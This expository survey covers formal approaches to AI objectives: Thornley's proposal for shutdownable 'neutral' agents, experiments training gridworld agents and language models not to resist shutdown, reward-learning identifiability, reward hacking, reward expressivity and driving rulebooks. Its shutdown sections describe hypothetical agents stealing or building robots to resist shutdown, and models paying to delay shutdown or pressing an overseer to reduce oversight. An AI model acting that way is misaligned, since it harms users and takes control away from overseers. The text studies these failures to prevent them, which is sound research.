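### Recklessness and loopholes

A neutral agent might also be reckless. In choice 3, it steals because stealing leaves it a dollar better off whether shutdown comes early or late. The user's expected gain falls from $100 to $3, because the theft makes early shutdown almost certain. Thornley replies that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it to count theft as a loss. That works for faults people notice, but each fault still harms them until they correct it.

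Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues, "Either I will go to jail or I won't, and in both cases I'd rather have kept the money." The argument fails because paying the tax makes jail less likely. Thornley replies to a similar example that such reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one of the outcomes whose probability the choice affects, and that a POST agent has no preference about how long it runs. This reply shows that the agent is consistent, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's practical objection, because the user may have good reason to want the agent to run for longer.

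Neutral agents can also have reason to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent earns $2 before any shutdown, and a coin toss then determines what happens next. On heads, it is shut down late and earns nothing more. On tails, it has an 80 per cent chance of being shut down early, and it earns another $3 if it is not. Before the toss, it can build a robot to resist on its behalf, which would cut that chance to 20 per cent. The robot leaves the total for early shutdown at $2 but raises the average total for late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33, because the agent earns the extra $3 in a larger share of the late cases. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if doing so costs nothing.

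Thornley points out that the agent would refuse to pay $1 for the robot. But if dollars count equally at both lengths, it would pay up to about 42 cents, so safety depends on making such precommitments expensive. Thornley also expects the agent to choose the cheapest method, which people could usually see and stop, because the agent would not pay extra to hide it.

There is a similar loophole if the agent would treat surviving its own resistance as evidence that it is powerful. If this raised the late total for resisting in choice 1 from $2 to $10, resisting would score 10 and allowing shutdown would score 4. Thornley expects the agent to resist only feebly, since surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. These replies are plausible, but they depend on predictions about costs and beliefs that POST does not guarantee.

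### Rewarding random choice

Thornley and several colleagues designed a reward function, *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST), to train agents to satisfy POST. In training, the agent moves around a small grid and collects coins before shutdown. It can delay shutdown by stepping on a button, and the extra time usually lets it reach different coins.

1. The agent goes through the same grid many times, 32 in the later experiments. Every run looks the same to the agent, so it cannot tell which trajectory lengths it has already chosen.
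2. In run i, a coin of value c earns a reward of λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m. Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose its current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at the current length.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more reward, and the process repeats on other grids.

Dividing by m removes any advantage a length has because its coins are worth more. The exponent is the number of times the agent has already chosen the length, minus an even share of the earlier runs. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short length in seven of ten runs, the best short route now earns 0.81 and the best long route earns about 1.23. Over 32 runs, an agent that always takes the best route of one length earns about 16 in total, while an agent that picks a length at random each time and then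 takes the best route earns about 33 on average.

This incentive works only if the agent cannot keep track of the runs. An agent that kept track could earn about 37 by taking sixteen short routes and then sixteen long ones, without choosing randomly. A more capable agent that had a memory, or found a clue to its place in the sequence, might therefore learn such a schedule instead of the intended lack of preference.

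### What the experiments found

The experiments score agents on *neutrality* and *usefulness*. Neutrality here measures how random the agent's choice of length is, and equals −Σ_l P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability of length l. With two lengths, always choosing the same one scores 0, an 80–20 split scores 0.72 and an even split scores 1. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose.

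In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) used DReST to train simple agents in gridworlds and found that they learned to be useful and neutral. These agents stored their behaviour in tables, so the experiment could not test whether that behaviour carried over to new situations.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) instead trained neural networks with the standard reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids that were not used in training. They compared DReST with an ordinary reward for coins.

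| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents were more useful than the DReST agents on the training grids but less useful on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training grids.

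These scores do not measure the lost performance that Thorstad objects to. Suppose a short route leads to a coin worth 2 and a long route to a coin worth 4. An agent that always takes the long route collects 4, and a neutral agent collects 3 on average, yet both have perfect usefulness. If the long route led to a coin worth 400, the neutral agent would collect only 201 on average. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the everyday meaning of usefulness. They plan to test agents that satisfy Neutrality+, which should do better when they cannot simply pick a length.

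They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written choices between a coin available before shutdown and a more valuable one that required delaying shutdown. On 1,000 new choices with larger coins, a model trained with the ordinary reward always delayed shutdown. The DReST model took the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times, and its average neutrality of 0.966 means it chose nearly at random within individual prompts. Since the difference in coin value varied from prompt to prompt, this looks more like gaps than ties. But the difference was never more than 25 coins, while POST requires gaps that no number of coins would close.

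In another test, models could increase their expected reward by influencing a human overseer to reduce oversight. The model trained with the ordinary reward did this on 91 per cent of 100 prompts, and the DReST model did so on 47 per cent. A model that had only learned to choose at random between two options would also do so on about 50 per cent.

An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted in June 2026, addresses this with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models were trained only on choices whose results were certain. In the new test, they could make late shutdown more likely, which raised their expected score but lowered their score for each possible shutdown time.

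| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality between lengths | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likelier choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

Both models ended well below 50 per cent, so they had not simply become more random. This is the best evidence so far that training on lengths carries over to decisions about resisting shutdown. The models still fall short of Neutrality, which requires the agent never to pay. By Thornley's behavioural definition, a model that pays 30 per cent of the time lacks a preference between paying and not paying.

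Control tests also suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score at every length, as Neutrality requires. Llama was reluctant to do so even then, so it may have learned to avoid options that mention changing the shutdown time. The baseline was the models before fine-tuning, not models fine-tuned on an ordinary reward, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself.

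Nobody has yet shown that the pattern lasts in much more capable agents. Thornley is optimistic mainly because POST is a simple condition and trainers can easily observe which length an agent chose, whereas they may miss subtle attempts to disable a button. One reason the pattern might not last is that neutral agents violate the independence axiom, because mixing in a third lottery changes the averages at each length. Money pumps also exist for such agents, and an agent might change its own preferences to escape them. Thornley replies that such changes would be difficult and use up resources, and that a neutral agent would make them in whatever way used the fewest resources, which people would probably notice.

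### What the gaps contribute

A useful agent can satisfy POST only if its preferences form a partial order that leaves some trajectories unranked. If its preferences were complete and it preferred one trajectory to another of the same length, it would also have to prefer some trajectory of one length to some trajectory of another length. The derivation of Neutrality starts from POST, and DReST aims to produce the pattern of preferences POST describes, so both depend on the partial order.

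The final decision rule would still hold, however. Neutrality+ ranks every pair of same-length lotteries that it covers, and Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world faces only lotteries of this kind. A deployed agent would therefore have complete preferences over its actual options. It would lack preferences only in choices between guaranteed lengths, which it faces in training. Thornley says the incomplete preferences play a "vital but indirect role".

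The sum in Neutrality+ can be written without mentioning gaps, so a designer could try to train an agent on it directly, using choices between lotteries. The argument for training the agent to satisfy POST first is that choices between lengths that are certain are easier to reward accurately, but no experiment has compared the two routes. From order theory, the proposal uses only the difference between a gap and a tie, not meets, joins or fixed points.

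## Comparing reward functions, reward data and policies

Thornley's agents had scores for their results, such as dollars or coins. In reinforcement learning the score comes from a *reward function*, which gives a number to each transition (a state, an action and the state that follows). The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where the discount rate γ is below 1. The value of a policy is its average return. Reward functions for complicated tasks are hard to write down, so researchers often have a program infer one from demonstrations or comparisons, a method called *reward learning*. Usually many reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Whether this matters depends on what the learned function is for.

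### The reward learning lattice

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function f from reward functions to data. If R is the true reward function, the learner observes f(R) and, with unlimited data, settles on some R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). The *invariance partition* of f groups reward functions that produce the same data, which a learner therefore cannot tell apart.

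A use of the reward function, such as computing a policy, is also a function, so it too has an invariance partition. Two reward functions in the same part of this partition lead to the same policy, so confusing them is harmless. A source therefore suffices for a use exactly when the source's partition is at least as fine as the use's.

Suppose that every episode ends in outcome A, B or C, and that there are four candidate reward functions.

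| Reward function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| X | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Here is how four sources of data divide them.

| What the learner observes | Partition |
|---|---|
| The best outcome | {WXYZ} |
| A ranking of the outcomes | {WXY\|Z} |
| A ranking of all gambles over the outcomes | {WX\|Y\|Z} |
| Many noisy comparisons between outcomes | {W\|X\|Y\|Z} |

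Now suppose an agent must choose between a sure B and an even gamble between A and C. Under W the gamble is worth 1.5 on average and B is worth 1, so the gamble is better, as it is under X and Z. Under Y the gamble is worth 0.75, so B is better. The partition for this use is {WXZ|Y}, and the ranking of outcomes is not fine enough for it, because W and Y rank the outcomes alike. A learner given an error-free ranking of A, B and C would still not know which option to take.

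Noisy comparisons would settle it. Under the usual model, *Boltzmann noise*, a person who compares C with B picks C with probability

e^(βC) / (e^(βB) + e^(βC)),

where the letters stand for the outcomes' returns and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1, people pick C over B 88 per cent of the time under W and 62 per cent of the time under Y. They make more mistakes when the two returns are close, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap, which a perfect ranking hides. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out, this depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. If people picked the worse option 10 per cent of the time whatever the gap, their mistakes would add nothing to the ranking.

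The partitions get finer down the table because each source can be computed from the one below it. If g can be computed from f, then any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g, so the partition of f is at least as fine as that of g. Therefore, if an object groups together two reward functions that must be separated for a given use, nothing computed from that object can separate them.

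### What demonstrations and comparisons reveal

In tasks with many steps, two kinds of change to a reward function are especially hard to detect. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The γΦ(s′) added on entering s′ cancels with the Φ(s′) subtracted one step later, when rewards count γ times as much. Over a whole trajectory, the only effect is to subtract Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence. *Redistribution* changes how an action's reward depends on the next state, while keeping the action's average reward the same.

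The table lists the changes that leave each object the same. The *optimal Q-function* gives the average return from taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. A *Boltzmann-rational* policy chooses actions at random, with better actions more likely. The entry for the ranking of policies comes from *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

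| Object | Changes to the reward function that it does not reveal |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann comparisons of parts of trajectories | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Optimal Q-function | Redistribution |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Redistribution, potential shaping |
| Ranking of all policies by value | Redistribution, potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number |
| Set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |

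Each object in the table has a finer partition than the one below it. As a result, a noisy demonstrator reveals more than a perfect one. An optimal policy shows which actions are best, while a Boltzmann-rational policy also shows how much better they are. This matters because training often stops before reaching an optimal policy, and a learned reward function that has the right optimal policies may still rank the others wrongly. Skalse and Abate proved that optimal behaviour is never enough to recover the full ranking of policies, except in environments with one state and two actions.

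Most of the data sources that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues considered are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the data was collected. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because a random environment forces agents to choose between gambles. How much these comparisons reveal about the reward function depends on what people can compare. If outcome B could happen twice in a row, comparing two Bs with one C would separate W from Y. With γ at 0.9, two Bs are worth 1.9, which is less than C's value of 3 under one reward function but more than its value of 1.5 under the other.

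### Combining sources and changing environments

The partition for two sources together is the common refinement of their partitions, so sources with incomparable partitions give more information together than either does alone. If one source's partition is finer than the other's, the coarser source adds no information.

Q-values and the returns of whole trajectories are incomparable. Q-values fix the average reward of each action, but not how it depends on the next state. Returns fix that dependence, but allow potential shaping in which Φ is zero at every starting state. A change to the reward that left both unchanged would have to be potential shaping in which Φ(s) equals γ times the average of Φ(s′) for every action. This is impossible at the state where Φ is furthest from zero, because γ is below 1, unless Φ is zero everywhere. Together, the two sources therefore fix the reward of every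 transition that the agent could make. However, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that most sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, and suggested collecting data from several environments instead.

A reward function learned in one environment may be useless in another. Suppose that in training an action leads through the left or the right door with equal probability, and that its true reward is 1 either way. A learner that sees only behaviour might infer rewards of 101 for the left door and −99 for the right, which also average 1. If the left door comes up 60 per cent of the time after deployment, the action's expected reward under the learned function is 21 instead of 1. Other pairs of rewards that average 1 in training could have produced any value. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that this can happen for every action whose probabilities have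 changed, even slightly.

The result applies to everything that can be computed from a Q-function, including all the standard kinds of demonstration, because these are at least as ambiguous as the Q-function itself. Boltzmann comparisons between parts of trajectories avoid this ambiguity, at least for transitions that were possible in training, because the person sees which door the agent went through. Allowing the reward to depend only on the state and the action also removes the ambiguity, but then the learner cannot represent a person who cares which door the agent goes through.

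The refinement order passes the removal test here, because without it we would have a list of undetectable changes for each source but no general way to tell which source suffices for which use. We would also lose the step that extends the failure from Q-functions to demonstrations. The full lattice adds much less. The partitions of any set form a lattice, and the only lattice operation in these results is the common refinement, which here means looking at both sets of data. None of the main results uses a fixed-point theorem or the common coarsening, which would describe what each source reveals on its own.

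### Wrong assumptions about the person

So far the learner has known exactly how the person's behaviour depends on the reward function. Skalse and Abate extended the framework to learners that are wrong about this. The learner assumes a model f, but a person with reward function R behaves according to g, so the learner settles on a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). A further partition of the reward functions specifies which mistakes are acceptable, for instance by grouping those that rank all policies alike. The model f is *robust* to g if R′ is always in the same part as R. Skalse and Abate also require that f can explain any behaviour g produces, and that f gives different behaviour for reward functions in different parts.

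Some errors are tolerable. A person with β = 2 and reward function R behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 and reward function 2R, so a learner that wrongly assumes β = 1 doubles all the rewards, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate proved that every tolerable error, like this one, has the same effect as replacing the true reward function with an acceptable substitute. A model therefore tolerates errors only if its partition is strictly finer than necessary. If the two partitions coincide, such a replacement does not change the data, so there are no tolerable errors.

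They also proved that a wrong model never makes up for uninformative behaviour. Suppose the person would behave the same way under R₁ and R₂. The learner settles on a single explanation of that behaviour, which must be an acceptable substitute for both R₁ and R₂. R₁ and R₂ must therefore be acceptable substitutes for each other.

Under a partition, a tiny error and a disastrous one are equally unacceptable. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate therefore used a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when both rank all policies alike. Misjudging β is still harmless by this measure. But if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or how the environment works, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, and two reward functions 0.5 apart are nearly unrelated.

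To see why, suppose the person's discount rate is 0.99 and, under the true reward function, the loan gives 990 points now and takes 1,000 points at the next step. The person is indifferent to the loan, because 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.98 may infer from this that the loan gives only 980 points now. At the person's actual rate, the loan is worth −10 under the learned function, so an agent trained on that function would give up as many as 10 points to avoid a loan the person doesn't mind. A loan 100 times as large would make the error 100 times as large, so moving the two rates closer together puts no limit on the error.

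Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. A person with β = 1 chooses an option 50.025 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.001 points more than the alternative, and 49.975 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.001 points less. Opposite preferences can therefore produce almost identical policies.

These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions could rule some of them out. For example, a designer who knew that no single step was worth more than 10 points could exclude the loan. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward function, which the designer does not know.

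The results about distance do not depend on the refinement order. Closeness does not divide reward functions into groups, because one reward function can be close to a second, and the second close to a third, without the first being close to the third. Some of the partition results therefore become weaker. For example, if a wrong model guarantees an error of at most ε, two reward functions that produce the same behaviour can still be 2ε apart.

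### When optimising a proxy can backfire

A designer who cannot state the true reward function may train an agent on a simpler *proxy*. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when this is safe by comparing how the two functions rank policies. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if some policy π′ has a higher value than another policy π under one function and a lower value under the other. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy value never lowers the true value.

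Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom seems safe, because the one room it ignores can never outweigh a whole point elsewhere.

That changes if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing scores 0.5 on the second proxy, while one that cleans only the kitchen scores 0. Under the true reward, the first policy is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 1.

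Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can use any policy, random ones included, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s. Write the true and proxy rewards as vectors r and q, keep only the components along which policies can differ, and scale both to length 1. If a policy takes every action with some probability, we can shift its visits slightly in the direction r − q. The true value then changes in proportion to r·(r − q) = 1 − r·q, which is positive unless r and q are equal. The proxy value changes in proportion to q·(r − q) = r·q − 1, which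 is negative. The only escape is for r and q to be equal, or for one of them to have no component left to scale, which makes it constant over policies.

Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, does not help, because both sets still leave room for a small shift in every direction.

A finite set of policies may contain no nearby policies to shift to, and useful proxies always exist. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward function until it is about to reverse the order of some pair of policies. Because the policies' values change continuously, they must be equal before they can swap, and at that point the new function has created a tie without reversing any pair. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call the new function a *simplification* if it only merges ranks in this way and keeps all existing ties. In order theory, this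 gives a monotone map from the old ranking of policies to the new one. Simplifications always exist when the true function has no ties, but may not exist when it has many.

One worked example has two rooms, A and B. The agent starts in either room with equal probability and chooses at each step which room to be in next. The discount factor γ is 0.5. The table shows the expected discounted visits for each of the four deterministic policies.

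| Policy | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for A | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch every time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head for B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

With rewards of 0, 3, 2 and 1 for the four columns, heading for A and staying put are both worth 1, heading for B is worth 3 and switching is worth 5. This reward function simplifies a ranking in which staying put is slightly better than heading for A. Any reward function that gives three of the four policies the same value gives all four the same value.

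The authors acknowledge that their definition is strict. A dishwashing robot's reward function is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though the robot is very unlikely to find that policy and then abandon it to wash dishes. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a reward function repaired by its method is not hackable in this sense. This guarantee is easier to achieve, but the agent may still earn far less true reward than is possible.

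Hackability is defined as a disagreement between two rankings, so the definition needs the rankings. The impossibility result, however, comes from the geometry of weighted sums and uses no theorem of order theory. The looser definition compares only two policies, so it does not need the full rankings.

### Rankings that no reward function produces

The *reward hypothesis* in reinforcement learning holds that maximising a sum of rewards can capture every goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this for *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current transition. In their paper, a task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial order on policies or a partial order on trajectories. They found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward function can express.

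One example asks for a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that two policies that differ only in that state have the same value under every reward function. No reward function can therefore favor the requested action, but this seems a small loss, because nobody would see the difference.

Another example is more important, and the two rooms can illustrate it. Suppose the designer wants the agent either to stay put or to switch every time, and considers both better than heading for one room. Adding up the rows of the visits table shows that, for any rewards,

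3 × (stay put) + (switch) = 2 × (head for A) + 2 × (head for B),

where each term stands for the value of that policy. If staying put and switching were both better than the other two, the left side would be larger than the right, so no reward function can produce this ranking. The same equation explains a count by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, who found that reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict rankings of these four policies. A similar problem affects an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

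Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient way to check whether a reward function exists for a given set of acceptable policies.

1. Compute the expected visits of each acceptable policy, and of each policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action.
2. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value and to beat the others by at least ε. These conditions are linear, because values are weighted sums of rewards.
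3. Use linear programming to make ε as large as possible. If it is positive, the solution is a suitable reward function. If not, none exists.

When they applied this to random sets of policies in small environments, they found some inexpressible sets in nearly every setting they tried. The expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will be used.

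Using several reward functions at once removes some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of reward functions characterises it. Two functions are enough for the two rooms. One subtracts a point whenever the agent remains in A, the other subtracts a point whenever it remains in B, and a policy is acceptable if it scores at least −1 on both. The policy of heading for A scores −1.5 on the first function and the policy of heading for B scores −1.5 on the second, so both are rejected, while the two acceptable policies meet the threshold on both functions. Policies that differ only in unreachable states still score the same, however many functions there are.

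Partial orders play a smaller role in the work of Abel and colleagues than they seem to. A reward function expresses a partial order if it satisfies every comparison in the order. But it also ranks the pairs that the order leaves unranked, as Aumann's single utility function does. We could replace "partial order" with "list of required comparisons" and keep both the counterexamples and the algorithm.

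### Ranking the ways to state an objective

If Markov rewards cannot express a task, a designer can turn to other ways of stating objectives. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of them. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. This relation is a preorder, and the paper determines whether it holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself. The paper presents the result as a Hasse diagram, which draws an order as arrows and omits those that follow by transitivity.

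Five of the formalisms can each express a ranking that none of the other four can:

- *linear temporal logic*, which scores a policy by the probability that its trajectory satisfies a formula such as "the agent eventually presses the button";
- *limit average reward*, the average reward per step in the long run;
- *reward machines*, whose rewards can depend on a limited memory of earlier events;
- *regularised reinforcement learning*, which also scores how the agent distributes its choices between actions;
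- *outer nonlinear Markov rewards*, which apply a further function to a policy's ordinary value.

Suppose a policy presses the button with probability p at each step. If p is positive, however small, the agent eventually presses the button with probability 1, so the formula ranks all these policies equally and above the policy with p = 0. A discounted sum of rewards cannot produce this ranking because it changes continuously with p, so if it is the same for every positive p, it is also the same at p = 0. But a formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so in a deterministic environment it cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order, which ordinary rewards can do. Limit average reward ignores any difference that lasts for only a finite time.

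Outer nonlinear rewards can express the goal of succeeding at least half the time, with no credit for doing better. No way of scoring complete trajectories can express this goal if the agent maximises the average score, because a higher chance of success always raises the average.

Some formalisms are equally expressive. For example, applying an arbitrary function to a trajectory's return is exactly as expressive as assigning arbitrary scores to whole trajectories. This is because a designer can choose rewards that give every trajectory a different return, and the function can then map each return to any score. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this requires functions too irregular to be practical. They suspect that no formalism at the top of the diagram is feasible to optimise in general, and they did not study the trade-off between expressiveness and ease of training.

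The order itself is the finding here. Linear temporal logic and Markov rewards can each express something the other cannot, which numerical scores would hide. Transitivity also saved work, since many of the 289 answers follow from others. But the comparison uses no meets or joins, and the paper calls it a preorder rather than a lattice. All 17 formalisms also rank every pair of policies, so a designer who wanted a preferential gap between two policies would need a formalism outside the diagram.

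## Rules with a partial order of priority

Rulebooks are one way to state an objective that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, used them to specify how a car should balance safety, traffic law, comfort and speed. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) set out the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

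### How a rulebook ranks trajectories

A *rule* gives each trajectory a violation score, which is zero if the trajectory complies fully. For example, a speed-limit rule could count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a preorder of priority, so two rules may have equal rank or be incomparable. Write r(x) for the score that rule r gives trajectory x. Then x is at least as good as y exactly when

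for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some rule r′ of strictly higher priority has r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, wherever x does worse than y, x must do better on some more important rule.

Suppose there is a crate in a car's lane. Avoiding collisions has the highest priority and progress has the lowest. Lane keeping and comfort rank between them and are incomparable with each other.

| Trajectory | Collision (impact speed) | Lane keeping (seconds over the line) | Comfort (jolt to passengers) | Progress (seconds lost) |
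|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Swerve | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Swerving is better than braking gently because, although it is worse on lane keeping, it is better on collision, which has higher priority. The formula does not rank swerving against braking hard. Braking hard is worse on comfort and swerving is worse on lane keeping. Collision is the only rule with higher priority than either of these, and the two options score the same on it. Swerving also saves seven seconds, but progress has too low a priority to make up for crossing the line. This is a preferential gap, because saving one more second would not settle the comparison.

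Censi and colleagues proved that the formula always gives a preorder. To see why it is transitive, suppose x is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as z, and x is worse than z on some rule. Among that rule and those above it, take a highest one on which the three trajectories do not all score the same. They score the same on every rule above it, so x cannot be worse than y on it, and y cannot be worse than z. So x is better than z on this rule. It must therefore rank above the original rule, where x is worse than z, and it offsets that loss.

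They also proved that two trajectories tie only if they score the same on every rule. Giving lane keeping and comfort equal rank would therefore not settle the choice between swerving and braking hard. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) equates weighted sums with rules of equal importance, but the formula gives a weighted sum only after someone merges the rules into one.

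If the priorities form a total order, the formula uses a lower rule to compare trajectories only when they tie on all the higher ones. A partially ordered rulebook ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every total order that extends its priorities does. If a rule counts against x and no higher rule offsets it, we can place that rule directly below the ones that outrank it and above all the others, and x then ranks below y. In the crate example, two total orders extend the priorities. One favours braking hard, the other favours swerving, and both rank braking gently last.

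### Refining a rulebook

Censi and colleagues wanted regulators to set the most important priorities after public debate and manufacturers to fill in the rest. They proved that three operations preserve every strict preference between trajectories:

- *Adding a priority* between two incomparable rules. Placing lane keeping above comfort makes braking hard better than swerving.
- *Merging two rules of equal rank* into one whose score increases with both. If we add the jolt to twice the seconds over the line, swerving scores 5 and braking hard scores 6. If we count those seconds three times, swerving scores 7 and loses.
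- *Adding a rule below all the others.* This can only break ties.

Other changes can alter how two trajectories rank. If we merged the collision and comfort rules by adding their scores, braking gently would score 3 and braking hard 6, reversing the earlier ranking in which braking hard was better. A new rule about being hit from behind, on which braking hard does worse, would also reverse the ranking if we put it at the top. If we left it incomparable with the collision rule, the two trajectories would become unranked.

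A single priority can make a collision more severe. In one of nuTonomy's planning experiments, two vehicles appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before impact. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed.

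nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200. That makes 19,900 pairs of rules, which is one reason to arrange them in about a dozen ordered groups.

*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a regulator can amend an existing set of priorities by combining it with the new ones and adding every priority that follows by transitivity. If the result contains no cycle, it is the least restrictive amendment, because any other amendment that includes the new priorities refines it. If it contains a cycle, no consistent amendment exists, and the priorities in the cycle are the ones that clash. Adding the consequences of transitivity is a closure operator, like the one that filled in missing links between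 the states of the four-state device.

### How well a rulebook matches people's judgments

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested a rulebook of 14 rules that experts had written without seeing the data. They showed 65 experienced drivers pairs of simulated videos in which a car handled the same traffic scenario in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. The drivers gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs from 92 scenarios. On 763 of the pairs, more than 90 per cent of the answers agreed, while on 180, at most 60 per cent did.

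The rulebook left 118 pairs undecided, or 7 per cent. Most of these involved a trade-off between passing too close to a vehicle on the left and passing too close to one on the right, and the experts had not ranked those two rules. In others, neither video broke any rule, which the formula above treats as a tie rather than a gap in the ranking. On the remaining pairs, the rulebook matched the crowd's overall judgment 78.9 per cent of the time. The median driver matched it 84.1 per cent of the time.

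To cover all the pairs, Helou and colleagues added a small decision tree, trained on the drivers' answers, for those the rulebook left undecided.

| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the rules) | 79.1% |
| Rulebook with a decision tree for undecided pairs | 78.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% |

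The rulebook did about as well as the weighted sum, and its priorities ruled out some alarming choices. In one scenario, the random forest and the logistic regression both chose hitting a pedestrian over hitting a vehicle, while 29 of 34 drivers chose the opposite. But strict priority also caused errors. All 14 drivers who saw another pair preferred slightly crossing onto the wrong side of the road to passing very close to a vehicle, although the rule against crossing had higher priority. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations below a threshold learned from data. If the designer does this by scoring small violations as zero, the result is still a rulebook, but a violation just above the threshold will again outweigh any violation of a lower-priority rule.

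The study supports strict priorities more strongly than leaving rules unranked. It did not compare the rulebook with a totally ordered version, and the drivers sometimes had a clear preference where the rulebook did not rank the options. In one trade-off between left and right clearance, 11 of 14 drivers chose the same video.

### Several agents with private goals

Alessandro Zanardi and colleagues extended rulebooks to several agents in *posetal games* ("poset" is short for partially ordered set). Each agent has its own partially ordered rules, which score the result of everyone's actions. A joint action is an *equilibrium* if no agent could get a strictly better result by changing only its own action.

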